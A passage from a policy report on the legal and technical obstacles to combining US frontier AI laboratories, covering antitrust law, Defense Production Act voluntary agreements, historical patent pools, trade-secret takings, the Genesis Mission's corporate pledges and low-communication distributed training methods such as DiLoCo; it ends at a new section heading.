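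A joint training run could plausibly qualify under the Act as research, production or both. Even then, the partners could lose in court, and a judge could order them to stop. The Act doesn't cover dividing up markets, or exchanging information about prices and costs that the venture doesn't need. The Mercatus Center considers joint research most justified when it comes before commercial development and doesn't restrain competition later. Frontier AI fits this description badly because the result of the research is also the product. Three laboratories that train a model together must then decide who sells it, when and for how much, and the Act leaves those decisions to ordinary antitrust law.

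Sematech is a good example of what the Act can and can't do. Fourteen American chipmakers formed the consortium in 1987 with about $100 million a year from the Pentagon. They planned to work on manufacturing processes together, but their reluctance to show each other their best methods held them back, not antitrust law. Sematech ended up concentrating on the companies that supplied their equipment.

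### The 2026 campaign for an exemption

AI companies have complained for years that antitrust law discourages them from cooperating, even on security. Just Security reported that staff at leading developers often blame their own lawyers, and that the problem got worse in late 2024, when the two agencies withdrew their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 the agencies sought public comment on new guidance, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for safe harbours covering AI safety and cybersecurity. The agencies were still working on the guidance in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

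That month Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill for a narrow exemption. According to a summary from Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies could share information about adversaries' theft, distillation and weaponisation of American models. They would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action, and would bear the burden of proof if sued. The bill-tracking service PRIA interprets the bill as also letting companies agree to delay or limit AI. A similar amendment, sent to the House Rules Committee in June, would have withheld the exemption from companies that the attorney general or the FTC found to be acting in bad faith.

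The argument intensified in September. In an essay published on 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that some safety conversations between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that two days later Sam Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and the next day his policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. It also reports that on 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products.

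The plaintiffs, who had no leaked emails, wrote that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and cited Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs say the slowdown may harm paying subscribers. The complaint doesn't establish who is right, but it came six days after the essay, which shows how quickly private plaintiffs can act. Companies that announced a joint training run without legal protection could expect a similar lawsuit.

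FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In October the administration called the AI companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

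Most of the antitrust experts the Chamber polled for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a special exemption, though many wanted the agencies to give companies guidance. One cited the engineers' case and doubted that agencies may trade competition off against safety at all. The lawyer Evan Miller, however, thought in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave room for more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

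Nearly all of this concerns sharing warnings or slowing down, and none of the proposals would clearly protect companies that trained a model together, let alone merged. The administration's hostility may also be weak evidence of how it would treat a national project, because officials who distrust an exemption that companies design for themselves might readily approve cooperation that the officials direct.

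An American exemption would also have no force abroad. *AI & antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examines fourteen ways AI developers might cooperate and concludes that several could infringe Article 101 of the EU's main treaty, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Article 101 has an exception for agreements that promote technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, but the companies must show that the restrictions are indispensable and that substantial competition survives. A single American project would have trouble meeting the last condition. The paper considers cooperation for safety and shared benefit, which is easier to justify than a merger meant to beat another country. The companies could go ahead and risk fines, or sell less in Europe, which would cost them money but wouldn't stop a government that wanted the model for its own use.

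### The pandemic agreement of 2020

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives competitors a defence against antitrust claims when they cooperate under a government-sponsored voluntary agreement. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used it for an agreement covering masks, medicines and other medical supplies.

FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) sets out the steps that led to the agreement. FEMA first needed the attorney general's approval to consult the industry. On 12 May it announced a public meeting, which it held on 21 May, and it took comments until 5 June, receiving 34. The attorney general then had to find, after consulting the chair of the FTC, that no agreement with less effect on competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. FEMA's head had to certify that the agreement was necessary for national defence.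 Both steps were complete by 17 August, when the government published the finding and the text.

The companies still couldn't do much, because each product or task needed its own "plan of action", and each plan needed its own finding from the attorney general. FEMA held the first meeting to put the agreement into practice on 13 October. The first plan, for protective equipment such as masks and gloves, appeared in the Federal Register on 8 December (*Plan of Action To Establish a National Strategy*, 2020). That was 210 days after the first public notice, and more than eight months after the executive order that gave FEMA the authority.

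*COVID-19* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, describes how the companies' working groups collected data to improve the government's estimates of demand, coordinated distribution and wrote recommendations. The groups on medical devices, test kits and drugs met between June and August 2021 and found nothing that needed further meetings. FEMA added another plan, on healthcare supply chains, in early 2022. American production of N95 masks had grown from about 46 million a month in March 2020 to 281 million a month by May 2021, largely because of federal and private investment in factories.

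GAO's June 2025 report, *Defense Production Act*, says FEMA officials and industry representatives both thought the 2020 pandemic agreement came too late to matter much and duplicated other work. The officials partly blamed the Act's waiting periods, and FEMA had asked Congress for more flexibility in emergencies. FEMA was also learning as it went, and told GAO in 2021 that it could do the job faster next time.

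The Energy Department, the next agency to try, was no faster overall. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to seek voluntary agreements with nuclear fuel companies. The department had to write its own rules for section 708, and then scheduled a first meeting for 14 October, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Establish New Consortium for Nuclear Fuel Supply Chain* (2025). It moved quickly once it had a draft. The department gave the public one week in November to comment, according to its *DPA Consortium Voluntary Agreement Open for Public Comment* (2025), and the Justice Department's finding was in the Federal Register (2025) by 19 December. The finding for a revised agreement and its plans of action followed in the Federal Register (2026) on 23 April.

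| | Medical supplies | Nuclear fuel |
|---|---|---|
| President's order | 27 March 2020 | 23 May 2025 |
| First meeting with industry | 21 May 2020 | 14 October 2025 |
| Justice Department's finding on the agreement | 17 August 2020 | 19 December 2025 |
| Plan or plans of action | 8 December 2020 | 23 April 2026 |
| Order to plan | 8½ months | 11 months |

### What an AI agreement would repeat

An agreement between AI laboratories would have to go through most of the same steps. An agency would need delegated power and rules of its own. The Energy Department, which Harris and Harris suggest should supervise the project, now has both. The attorney general would have to approve the consultation, the agency would have to publish notices and hold a meeting, and both would have to make their findings in writing. The laboratories would then have to sign a plan of action detailed enough to cover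 what they meant to do.

Setting up an agreement in two or three months looks possible if the attorney general is willing, the comment period lasts one week and the earlier texts serve as models, but nobody has done it that fast. Companies can also begin technical preparation during the formal steps, because section 708 protects them while they develop an agreement as well as when they carry it out.

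In return the laboratories would get a defence that works in criminal cases and private suits and also covers state antitrust law, which is much better protection than a friendly administration's promise not to sue. But under the 2020 terms, a company that relied on the defence had to prove that its conduct fell within the plan, and the attorney general could change or end the agreement at any time. Companies could also leave on 15 days' notice. A national project would be badly damaged if a member left after a dispute and took a third of the accelerators with it, so the government would presumably want separate contracts that commit members to stay.

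Sharing information is the bigger difficulty. FEMA generally collected competitively sensitive information itself rather than asking companies to share it directly with each other. Wherever feasible, it combined the data and removed names before passing them on. Its definition of sensitive information included technical data, methods, programs and code, which engineers on a joint training run would have to read every day. FEMA's terms allowed direct sharing when necessary, under close supervision. An AI plan could use that exception, but it would become the normal way of working, and the officials in the room would need to be able to follow a conversation about training code.

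A full merger fits section 708 even less well. The attorney general would have to find that nothing less anticompetitive could reasonably achieve the purpose, and a joint training run is an obvious alternative. The 2020 agreement could also last only five years unless the government extended it, and its antitrust defence did not cover anything the companies did after it ended. FEMA planned to ask departing companies to delete most of the information they had obtained from the others. Companies can delete files, but an engineer who has spent a year working on a competitor's code will still remember the useful parts.

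### The aircraft patents of 1917

Shortly before the United States entered the First World War, two companies held the most important aircraft patents. Wright-Martin owned the Wright brothers' patent on controlling an aeroplane in flight. Curtiss, which had lost a years-long court fight with the Wrights, had patents of its own. In December 1916 Wright-Martin asked other manufacturers for 5 percent of the price of each aircraft, with a minimum of $10,000 a year. Curtiss wanted royalties as well. Manufacturers worried about being sued, and the army and navy worried about paying for the royalties.

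Congress gave the government some leverage on 4 March 1917, when it set aside $1 million to buy the basic patents or take them and pay compensation. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a federal research body that later became part of NASA, then worked out a deal with the industry. On 24 July the manufacturers set up the Manufacturers Aircraft Association, whose members licensed their aircraft patents to each other.

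A member paid $200 for each aircraft it built. Wright-Martin received $135 of this and Curtiss $40, and the association kept $25 for its expenses. Payments to each of the two companies would stop at $2 million or when its patents expired. Wright-Martin would reach its limit after nearly 15,000 aircraft. People complained that the payments were too generous, and the association halved the fee in 1918.

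The agreement came less than five months after the appropriation and about three and a half months after the declaration of war. The companies started the pool before the attorney general advised, in October 1917, that it did not violate antitrust law. A later attorney general disagreed, and the Justice Department sued the association in 1972. A court order ended the pool in 1975.

Historians have usually described the pool as the solution to a deadlock that held back American aviation. In a 2015 article on what they called the myth of the patent hold-up, Ron Katznelson and John Howells argued that the patents had not stopped anyone from building aircraft. They argued that the industry was small because the government had bought so few planes, and that the government used the pool to get the patents cheaply. They may well be right. Whether or not there was a deadlock, both patent owners had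 good reasons to settle quickly, because they faced the threat of condemnation and the promise of very large orders. Congress appropriated $640 million for aviation on the day of the agreement.

The companies pooled permission to use each other's patents. Each kept its factories, engineers and designs, and a licence did not give a company the skill to build a good aircraft. The first American-built DH-4, a British design that became the main American combat plane, reached France in May 1918, ten months after the pool began. A government that wants to merge AI laboratories has almost the opposite problem, because patents are not what keeps the laboratories from copying each other. Google patented the transformer, the design behind most language models, and competitors have used it for years without any known lawsuit from Google.

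### Using a patent without permission

The government would not need a pool for patents today, because of a 1910 statute, now 28 U.S.C. § 1498, which Congress strengthened in 1918 to protect wartime contractors. If the government uses a patented invention, or a contractor uses it for the government with its consent, the owner can't get a court order to stop them. The owner can only sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". The government doesn't have to negotiate first. With that consent, a company training a model for a national project could therefore start using a rival's patented method immediately, even if the royalty took years to settle.

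The same statute covers copyright, and therefore source code. But it only takes away the owner's right to stop an unauthorised use, and doesn't make the owner hand anything over. This hardly matters with a patent, because an inventor has to publish the invention to get one. A laboratory, however, keeps its training code on its own servers, so permission to use the code doesn't help anyone without a copy.

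The statute does not mention trade secrets, though they make up most of what would be useful to a merged project. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Unpublished training methods and records of failed experiments easily fit this definition. Model weights probably do too, as long as the company doesn't release them. (Their copyright status is doubtful, because a training run produces them rather than a person.) A federal employee who passes a company's trade secrets to a competitor without legal authority commits a crime, so officials who inspect one laboratory couldn't quietly share what they learn with another.

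Trade secrecy stops being a legal obstacle if the companies consent, because they can license their secrets to each other or to a joint venture. But they would have to agree on what each contribution was worth before the others had seen it, since a company that revealed its secrets could not take them back if the talks failed.

### Trade secrets as property

The leading case on the government's use of trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To get permission to sell its pesticides, Monsanto had to submit health, safety and environmental data to the Environmental Protection Agency, and it had spent more than $23 million on such data. Congress had let the agency use one company's data when considering a competitor's application, and disclose some of the data to the public. Monsanto argued that this took its property.

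The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. It also recognised that a trade secret is especially easy to destroy, because once others know it, the owner loses the right to exclude them. But Monsanto's right to compensation depended on what it had reason to expect. From 1972 to 1978 the law had promised confidentiality for data that companies marked as secret, so using data from those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted after 1978, because it knew the new rules by then. The Court also refused to block the law, because Monsanto could sue for compensation after any taking.

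This is fairly encouraging for a government that wants to combine laboratories. If a valid statute authorised it to take the weights and training methods, the companies would normally have to accept payment. Without such a statute, they could ask a judge to stop the taking, as the steel companies did in 1952. Rozenshtein considered whether the Defense Production Act gives the government that authority over an unwilling firm in Anthropic's case.

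The treatment of Monsanto's later data suggests another approach. Congress could require a licence for frontier training runs and make sharing technical information a condition, so that companies would know the terms in advance. But this might not work, because in 2015 the Supreme Court held that permission to sell raisins was not a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for part of the crop. The justices distinguished pesticides because they are dangerous, and the government would no doubt argue that frontier models are dangerous too. Even then, it would probably have to pay for secrets that the laboratories developed before the licensing law.

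### What the government would have to pay

Courts usually set compensation at fair market value, the price a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller at the time of the taking. They base it on what the owner lost, which can be very different from what the government gained. So even if a model turned out to be worth trillions to the military, that alone wouldn't entitle its makers to trillions.

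If the government took a whole listed company, the share price would be a natural starting point for compensation. Courts generally disregard changes in value that the government's own project causes, so officials couldn't announce a seizure, wait for the shares to fall, and pay the lower price. Investors would argue about which day's price to use, because AI shares can move a lot in a week.

Taking a copy of the weights would be much harder to price. Suppose a laboratory is worth $500 billion, and the government gives the laboratory's best model to a joint project that includes its competitors. The laboratory keeps its customers and its own copy. Its experts might say it had lost its lead and 60 percent of its value, or $300 billion. The government's experts might say a better model would have replaced this one within a year, and that the loss was 5 percent, or $25 billion. A judge would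 have few real prices to compare with either number, because companies rarely sell their best weights outright to a competitor.

The aircraft companies avoided this by agreeing on a fixed fee for something easy to count. An AI project could charge a fee per accelerator-hour or, as Harris and Harris suggest, split revenue according to market value. Those are reasonable ways to pay companies that agree to join, but a judge deciding what the Constitution requires would still have to determine how much each owner had lost.

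Disputes over compensation don't have to delay the merger, though. When Penn Central and several competing railroads in the Northeast were bankrupt, Congress combined them through a statute that became law at the start of January 1974. The new company, Conrail, took over their trains and tracks on 1 April 1976. The Supreme Court had allowed the plan to go ahead because the former owners could sue the government if they got too little. Penn Central's estate settled for about $2.1 billion roughly five years after the takeover, and Conrail ran the railroads in the meantime.

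Conrail's takeover came 27 months after the law, even though its predecessors were failing and could not hold out for long. Healthy AI companies would have more money for lawyers and more allies in Congress. But much of Conrail's time was spent deciding which lines to keep, and an urgent project could postpone such decisions.

### Which obstacles can stop a merger

Antitrust law is the only one of these obstacles that can completely block companies from combining, because a judge can forbid the merger. An administration that likes the merger can approve it quickly but can't prevent a state from suing. Section 708 largely removes the antitrust risk for a joint training run, though it would probably add two to eleven months. A permanent merger would be safer with an act of Congress.

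Patents are a minor obstacle because the government can use them first and pay later. If the owners of trade secrets are willing to share them, the secrets mostly add to the project's cost, though a disagreement over price could prevent a deal. If an owner refuses, the project can be stopped until the government finds a statute that lets it take the secrets. Congress could remove all of these legal obstacles in one law, as it did for the railroads, by authorising the merger and leaving the owners to seek compensation in court, but it could not require the researchers to stay.

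## The Genesis Mission: what rival American firms contribute voluntarily

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI already take part voluntarily in the Genesis Mission, a government programme led by the Department of Energy to speed up scientific research with AI. When President Trump created the programme on 24 November 2025, he compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The companies' contributions are the best evidence so far of what competing laboratories will give to a national effort when they are free to refuse.

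### The order and the machines

*Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), the executive order, requires the energy secretary to build an American Science and Security Platform that would connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, commercial cloud computing, federal scientific data and robotic laboratories. Researchers would use it to train scientific models, such as one that predicts how a new material will behave, and to run AI agents that test hypotheses. The order doesn't mention AGI or building a single frontier model, and it gives the government no new power over companies. Most of what it requires depends on money that Congress has already appropriated.

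The secretary had 90 days to identify available computing, including from industry partners, and 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate a first working version on at least one scientific problem.

The laboratories are getting some large machines. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps public notes on the programme, lists Lux at Oak Ridge, with about 10,000 AMD accelerators, and Equinox at Argonne, with about 10,000 from Nvidia. Argonne is also getting Solstice, for which Nvidia and Oracle announced 100,000 Nvidia accelerators in October 2025. Constantin (2026) reports in *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years* that Nvidia supports seven new systems at Argonne and Los Alamos. Solstice would be big enough for serious training runs, but xAI's cluster in Memphis already had about 200,000 somewhat older chips in 2025.

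### Who joined

The department took 24 days to recruit the companies. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), published on 18 December, lists the 24 organisations that had signed memorandums of understanding. Besides the four laboratories, they included Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, AMD, Oracle and Palantir, but not Meta. The department said anything the organisations made for the mission would be "architecture-agnostic", meaning it would not depend on one company's chips.

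The companies signed quickly, partly because they promised so little. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes the company's memorandum as a framework for sharing information and coordinating, with projects left to later agreements. Some signatories already had projects with the laboratories, and at least one start-up, Radical AI, negotiated its own wording, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*.

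The department followed this with a Genesis Mission Consortium, which the research institute RTI International administers and which has working groups on AI models, data standards, computing infrastructure and robotics. RTI International says members will collaborate in these groups "under future project agreements", so joining doesn't commit a company to any particular project. In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) counted 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies among the members, along with its own laboratories and weapons sites. A day later, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) gave a total of more than 340, including 157 private companies. Both counts include rivals from every part of the industry.

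### Five billion from the government, 2.4 billion from companies

On 22 July 2026 the administration announced more than $5 billion in federal money for the mission, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). More than 15 agencies are to contribute research awards, data and facilities. The Energy Department selected 278 projects that day. It had received more than 5,000 proposals, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects*. Skinner reported that the Pentagon expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in 2027.

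Lockwood believes the department took the $293 million it offered for the programme in March 2026 from other research budgets and relabelled it. He also found that much of a $320 million package from December 2025 predated the mission. This doesn't show that the July money was relabelled too, but it is a reason not to treat the $5 billion as the cost of a new national project.

Separately, consortium members had pledged more than $800 million by July in compute, model access, cloud services, expertise and cash. On 8 October the administration announced $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits from 11 partners (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The two totals may overlap, so adding them could count some pledges twice.

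*Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research* (Constantin, 2026) lists the amounts pledged by five of the October donors. They add up to $2 billion, which leaves about $400 million for the other six. The table also includes the July announcements from Microsoft and IBM and earlier help to the laboratories.

| Firm | Pledge | Compute | Model access | Weights | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
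| **Nvidia** | $1 billion over five years | Support for cloud providers that serve government; also university research and quantum computing | None announced | None announced | Expertise for research projects |
| **AMD** | $500 million | Part of the tools and credits | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| **OpenAI** | $200 million | Part of the tools and credits | Models for laboratory scientists | Models installed on a Los Alamos supercomputer | Staff work with laboratory scientists |
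| **Anthropic** | $150 million | Part of the tools and credits | Claude | None announced | A dedicated engineering team |
| **Google** | $150 million | Part of the tools and credits | AI co-scientist, a research assistant | None announced | None announced |
| **Microsoft** | $60 million | $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years | Through the credits | None announced | $20 million of engineering and other support |
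| **IBM** | Up to $50 million | Access to quantum computers over five years | None announced | None announced | Leads one project |

Anthropic's engineers are the closest the Genesis Mission comes to a company lending its team. EnergyNow (2025) reported that they would build agents and specialised "skills" for the laboratories and connect Claude to other software. This is the kind of work a software supplier does for an important customer. It doesn't involve showing anyone how to train Claude, and it doesn't require working with OpenAI's engineers.

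The one entry under weights is for OpenAI, which put reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, where researchers from the three nuclear weapons laboratories share them. A copy of the weights must therefore be on the government's machine, though laboratory staff may not be able to inspect or copy the file, and OpenAI hasn't said that any competitor can. The arrangement shows that a leading company will place weights in a secure government facility if it trusts the terms. A national project would need several companies to do this at once, and would need permission to change the models as well as run them.

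### What the contracts protect

Under the U.S. Department of Energy's template contracts, *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), a company or university with a funded project signs an agreement with the department and then a project agreement with its partners, which may include a national laboratory. The partners have 30 days to sign. The templates leave several choices to negotiation, so final contracts can differ.

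The data agreement separates what each partner brings from what the project creates. Both categories explicitly include model weights and code. A company keeps what it brings, and gives everyone working on the project a free licence to use it for that project only. The company can revoke the licence, and its partners then need a new one to keep using the material. If OpenAI and Google joined the same project, each could use the model the other contributed. But a licence to use a model doesn't oblige its owner to hand over the weights, so both companies could presumably offer their models through an interface, as they usually do.

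Each partner owns what it develops alone, and partners jointly own what they develop together. The difficult case is a fine-tuned model, which a team makes by giving an existing model extra training on special data. The template offers three solutions:

- the partner that did the extra training owns the new weights, subject to the original model's licence;
- the partners own the new weights jointly;
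- the laboratory owns the architecture and training code, while the company owns the weights for the specific task.

Partners can also mark results as protected for five years. They have to keep training logs, settings and model versions in enough detail to reproduce the results. Keeping such records is ordinary scientific practice for a model of fusion plasma. If officials wrote the same clause into a contract for a frontier model, they would be asking for much of the information needed to recreate it, and the companies would probably object.

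The security terms are stricter than in an ordinary research grant. Foreign organisations can't take part without a waiver, and partners must do the work in the United States unless the department agrees otherwise. For two years after a project ends, partners need permission to share unpublished results with foreign-controlled organisations. Access to data and models must be as narrow as possible, with logs of who used what. Outside cloud services may not keep the project's data or train on it. These rules would be useful in a national project, but the requirement to work in the United States would be awkward for Google DeepMind's researchers in London.

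None of these documents provides for rival companies to share frontier weights or training methods with each other, or to train a frontier model together. The order does call for "model-sharing agreements", but in a passage about collaboration between agencies and outside partners. A signed contract could go further than the templates, though it would be surprising if OpenAI and Google had agreed to train a frontier model together without either company or the White House mentioning it.

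### Access for scientists, competition between firms

The Genesis Mission therefore reaches only the first degree of pooling, shared access, and only in one direction. Each company gives scientists and agencies access to its machines or models, but the companies don't get access to each other's. Google gets no time on OpenAI's clusters, and Anthropic can't use Nvidia's pledge to train the next Claude. Some project teams may train scientific models together and put them on the department's American Science Cloud. That would be a small joint training run, but the companies aren't competing to sell those models to a mass market.

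A few universities have gone a little further towards pooling among equals. The University of Kentucky and 14 others in its region formed a research computing consortium, one of the regional "superintelligence" consortia that date from the same day as the October pledges, according to the University of Kentucky's *UK partners with regional universities in super intelligence computing consortium*. Sharing machines could help many scientists, but the universities have no frontier models to combine. A private National Compute Grid also launched in October. It can't requisition accelerators, so it can offer only those that owners choose to contribute, and owners can rent them elsewhere for a better price.

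### How much compute the pledges would buy

Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $91 billion on capital investments in 2025, mostly servers and data centres, and planned to spend nearly twice as much in 2026. At the 2025 rate, it spends $2.4 billion in less than ten days. Google's own pledge of $150 million equals about 14 hours of that spending. The comparison is rough because Alphabet's money buys equipment that lasts for years, while the credits buy time on equipment. It may also overstate what the donors give up, since credits cost a company less than their list price, particularly on machines that would otherwise be idle.

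If an accelerator rents for $3 an hour, $2.4 billion would still pay for 800 million hours, or about 91,000 accelerators running for a year. That would be enough for a large training run if all the money bought compute and all the machines were in one cluster. But Nvidia is spreading its share over five years and spending some of it on university grants and quantum computing, and the other credits come from companies with different chips in different places. Constantin wrote of the October pledges that "credits are not capacity," because the donors sell the same machine time to paying customers and nobody has explained how they will reserve any of it for scientists.

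### A framework for an emergency, or a good customer

An optimist could see the mission as the framework for a national project. The Energy Department already has a list of willing companies, standard contracts, security rules and secure sites where at least one company has installed models. In an emergency, officials could use these to start a much bigger project without first having to identify partners. The department could also reuse the rules for voluntary agreements that it wrote for the nuclear fuel companies. The mission has moved fairly quickly for a government programme, going from an executive order to 278 selected projects in eight months.

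The alternative explanation is that the companies want to keep the government as a valuable customer. Scientists who get free credits may learn to depend on one company's tools and pay for them later, which is why cloud companies have long given credits to start-ups and universities. When Trump launched the mission, Amazon announced up to $50 billion for federal data centres and AI services, according to Particle News, about twenty times the October pledges. Competing for this business gives companies good reason to join the same consortium, but not to help each other within it.

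Anthropic's position in October makes the second interpretation more convincing. It pledged its $150 million to the Energy Department's scientists two weeks after losing to the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit, and it kept fighting the case. The pledge is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would accept government control of its models.

On present evidence, I think the customer explanation is more accurate, although the emergency explanation is right that having contracts and contacts ready might save a national project a few months. The companies would still have to agree to reserve a large part of their clusters, let competitors' engineers see their training code, and give up control of their best weights, all of which they have so far kept out of the mission. Even the government's own new machines would be hard to use as a single system, since Lux has AMD chips in Tennessee and Solstice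 has Nvidia chips in Illinois.

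## Training one model across separate sites and different chips

Even if every company agreed to join, a merged project would face the problems of distance and different chips, as Lux and Solstice do. Faster network links make distance matter less. Combining different chips requires new software, and engineers can only find out whether it works by testing it.

### How accelerators divide a training run

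At each training step, the accelerators process a batch of text, often millions of tokens (words or parts of words). They use it to calculate the gradient, a list with one number per weight that determines how that weight should change.

A frontier model is far too big for one chip, so engineers divide the work in several ways at once:

- Tensor parallelism splits a single matrix multiplication among chips, which must combine their partial results many times in each step.
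- Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Different chips hold different sub-networks, so data moves between them constantly.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips some of the model's layers. Each group passes its results to the next, as on an assembly line.
- Data parallelism gives each group a full copy of the model and a different share of the batch. The groups average their gradients before changing the weights.

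The averaging keeps the copies identical. If two sites trained for weeks without it, they would end up with two different models, each of which had learned from half the data.

Data parallelism suits long distances best because it needs only one exchange per step, and much of that exchange can happen while the chips are still calculating. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained Llama 4 using data parallelism between buildings and pipelines between zones of a building, and kept everything else inside a zone. Only 11.3 percent of the traffic passed between buildings. The paper also found that running the pipeline between buildings could be better for mixture-of-experts models with very many sub-networks, because the gradient gets so large.

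### How long one exchange takes

Suppose K sites each hold a copy of the model and a gradient of B bytes. The usual method cuts the gradient into K pieces. The sites pass the pieces around a ring, each adding its own numbers, until every site has the complete sum of one piece. This takes K − 1 transfers of B/K bytes. Another K − 1 transfers give every site all the finished pieces. If each site can send W bytes per second,

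time per exchange = 2(K − 1)/K × B/W.

A model with one trillion weights, or parameters, takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes each. Two sites linked at 1 terabit per second (an eighth of a terabyte per second) can exchange that much in 16 seconds. With ten sites the exchange takes 29 seconds, and it stays below 32 seconds however many join. Bandwidth therefore affects the time much more than the number of sites does.

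If the calculation for one step takes 10 seconds and the 16-second exchange between sites can't overlap with it, the chips are idle for 16 of every 26 seconds. Exchanging updates only every 100 steps cuts the average idle time to 0.16 seconds a step, less than 2 percent of the total.

Real links differ enormously. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) advertises a system that carries 136 terabits per second between sites 83 km apart. China Mobile reported 70 gigabits per second over 5,000 km, according to China Electronics News' *中国移动围绕三大方向发布算力网络十大策源技术* (2025), an article on the carrier's network technologies. Google trained a test model across four American regions with only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, as Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, explains. For two sites and a trillion parameters, the formula gives:

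| Bandwidth | One exchange | Average per step, exchanging every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 136 terabits per second | 0.12 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| 1 terabit per second | 16 seconds | 0.16 seconds |
| 70 gigabits per second | 3.8 minutes | 2.3 seconds |
| 5 gigabits per second | 53 minutes | 32 seconds |

Two sites joined by the fastest link could train a model almost as if they were one site. A government could probably pay for several such links, though laying new fibre takes time. Sites joined by ordinary links have to exchange data less often.

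### DiLoCo and its successors

Researchers at Google DeepMind published a method for this in 2023 and named it DiLoCo, for "distributed low-communication". Every site starts with the same weights and trains alone for H steps on its own data. The sites then work out how far their weights have moved, average the movements and treat the average as if it were a gradient. A second, "outer" optimizer (a rule for turning gradients into weight changes) applies it to the old weights, and every site continues from the result. With M sites,

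Δ = (1/M) × Σ (old weights − weights at site m)

new weights = OuterOpt(old weights, Δ).

If a weight starts at 1.00 and one site moves it to 0.90 while another moves it to 0.94, the average movement is 0.08, and plain averaging would set the weight to 0.92. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also uses momentum, so it changes the weight by more when successive rounds move it in the same direction. This produced much better models than plain averaging.

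DiLoCo synchronizes sites only once every H training steps, which divides the total traffic by H, but the whole model still has to cross the link at once. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) instead sends the model in fragments, one after another, while training continues. The sites still have to keep pace with each other, so a breakdown at one can stop them all, and large runs break down often. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, taught at Argonne, Foreman (2026) planned half an hour on starting a run and an hour on keeping it running.

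*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets sites train at different speeds. A central synchroniser collects fragments of the model from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. A site that fails can rejoin later. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the system spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for a conventional run that could drop broken machines.

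The loss of quality was small. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens scored 69.8 percent on text tests with the new method and 70.1 percent with the conventional one, and the two versions did about equally well on images. Results were also comparable at 9 billion parameters. The run across four regions used a 12-billion-parameter model and finished more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have over those links. Douillard reports that, in simulation, training across eight data centres required 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth instead of 198.

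Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, is a much bigger model. Anyone with suitable machines could join its training over the internet, and participants used a descendant of DiLoCo that also compresses the updates. Its developers found it competitive with centrally trained models that used similar amounts of compute. But they didn't train the same model at a single site for comparison, so the loss of quality from distributed training is hard to judge. Training its 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens took roughly a fortieth of the compute that outsiders estimate was used for the original GPT-4.

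Given these tests, rare exchanges would probably work for a frontier model, but relying on them for a project's main run would be risky. Douillard and colleagues found that their method compares better with ordinary training as models grow. Meta's engineers, however, consider only methods that leave the mathematics of training unchanged, to avoid complicating the model developers' work. Data Center Richness, an industry newsletter, expects distributed compute to supplement the biggest clusters without replacing them.

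### Frontier models trained in several places

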